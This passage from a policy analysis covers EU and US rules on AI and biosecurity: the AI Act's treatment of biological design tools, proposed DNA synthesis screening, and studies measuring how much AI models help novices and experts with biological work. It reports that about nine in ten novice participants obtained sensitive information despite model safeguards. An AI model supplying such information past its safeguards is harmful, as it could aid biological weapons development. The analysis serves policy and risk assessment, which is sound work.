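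The rule hardly applies to biological design tools. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text, speech, images or video. Evo 2 exceeds the compute threshold but produces DNA sequences, so it would not normally count as general-purpose. Its training also used less than a quarter of the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. A European company could train a protein-design model ten times the size of Evo 2 without having to test it for biological misuse under these provisions.

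Lawmakers wrote the Act's rules for general models in response to ChatGPT, and specialised biological models fell outside the definition. They did not weigh the risks of the two kinds of model against each other. The division still makes some sense, because a chatbot can help millions of people with no scientific training, while few people can use a protein-design model.

### The EU Biotech Act

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a European Biotech Act, meant mainly to help the industry by speeding up clinical trials and attracting investment. It would also set the EU's first common rules on DNA synthesis screening. These would cover "biotechnology products of concern", which include synthetic DNA or RNA with dangerous sequences and the benchtop machines that can make them.

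Sellers would have to screen orders, check that customers have a legitimate need for the product, and report suspicious requests to national authorities. These rules would apply regardless of who funds the customer. If the American university and start-up in the earlier example were in Spain, the seller would have to screen both orders.

As of December 2026, Parliament and the member states do not appear to have adopted the proposed regulation, which contains the screening rules. *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (Euronews, 2026) reports that health ministers agreed in June 2026 on changes to the rules for genetically modified microorganisms and the processing of organs. Those changes are in a separate directive that accompanies the regulation. Until the regulation is adopted, European suppliers screen voluntarily or because American customers require it.

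The EU is acting later than the United States, but it is right to target sellers. It can regulate every seller in its market, whereas the White House can only set conditions on federal funding. If both keep to their present plans, the EU may have the more complete system by the end of the decade.

### How much AI helps novices

The case for all these rules depends on how much AI adds to what people can already do with search engines and textbooks. Studies up to 2024 found that it added little. In an OpenAI study with 100 participants, access to GPT-4 produced small improvements that were not statistically significant. Newer models have done much better, at least on written tests.

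The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025 by the non-profit SecureBio and others, has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists, who could use the internet but not AI, correctly answered 22% of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%, better than 94% of the experts. The test shows that AI can supply troubleshooting knowledge that is hard to find in print, but it does not measure whether a beginner could use it.

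Two experiments from early 2026 addressed that question with different results. In one, by Scale AI and SecureBio, people without biology training worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks with either AI models or only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and they also did better than experts with only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores. About 90% said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

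In the other experiment, the research organisation Active Site and its partners randomly assigned 153 novices to use either mid-2025 AI models or only the internet, and gave them eight weeks to complete a series of biological procedures in a laboratory. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) finished the core procedures, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made no difference or even made success somewhat less likely.

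AI companies also run their own trials. In May 2025 Anthropic asked small groups to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants using its Claude Opus 4 model scored 63% on average, while those using only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stricter safeguards, so it released the model with them.

Sceptics can point out that the large effects all come from written work. A plan can earn high marks from graders and still fail in the laboratory, where skill with equipment and living cells matters more than information. The company trial was also small, and its participants were not terrorists with months to practise. On this view, the laboratory experiment is the only realistic test, and it found no clear benefit.

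That conclusion is too strong. So few people in either group finished that even a real doubling of the success rate would be hard to detect. The participants also used models that are now more than a year old, and AI has advanced very quickly since then. The experiment is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn beginners into competent laboratory scientists in eight weeks, but it provides little evidence about the models of December 2026.

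### How much AI helps experts

The evidence of practical benefit is stronger for trained scientists, though it comes from demonstrations of harmless work, not controlled trials. One example is the virus designs for killing bacteria. In another, OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio reported in December 2025 that GPT-5 suggested changes that made a standard method of copying DNA 79 times as efficient. Human scientists carried out the experiments.

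Neither result shows how much AI would help an expert who wanted to cause harm. Experts already have most of the necessary skills, so AI might only save them time. But experts, unlike beginners, can recognize and discard an AI's bad suggestions. Regulators have concentrated on whether AI makes misuse easier for novices, but the laboratory evidence suggests that they should pay at least as much attention to how much it helps experts.

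### Which rules the evidence supports

The case for universal DNA synthesis screening is the strongest. The laboratory experiment suggests that physical work remains a serious obstacle for novices, and screening adds another obstacle at that stage. Screening also applies to experts, and it works the same way whether a customer used a chatbot, a design tool or no AI, so its value does not depend on the disputed question of how much AI helps. The American policy of 2026 uses the right method but exempts too many buyers, so the bills in Congress and the EU's proposed regulation deserve priority over any new rule for AI models.

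The computer-based results also justify requiring developers of the largest general models to test for biological misuse and maintain safeguards, as the EU does. Nine in ten participants got past the safeguards with little trouble, so companies should not be the only judges of whether their protections work. The tests should include laboratory work, at least occasionally, because written tests have shown much larger effects than laboratory tests.

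For specialised biological models, the evidence supports reporting and expert review more than bans. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), deals with general-purpose models, biological data and biological AI tools separately. This is sensible because a rule based on compute can miss a small model trained on sensitive data. A developer could tell the government what data it used and which dangerous abilities it tested for, without hindering research much. Biden's order could have become the basis for such a system if BIS had followed through on its separate survey.

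The Treasury's threshold has the weakest support. None of these studies shows that a biological model becomes more dangerous at 10^24 operations, or that keeping American investors out of a Chinese laboratory makes an attack less likely. The ban may still be a reasonable way to avoid helping a rival's military, but that is a different aim from preventing the misuse of biology.
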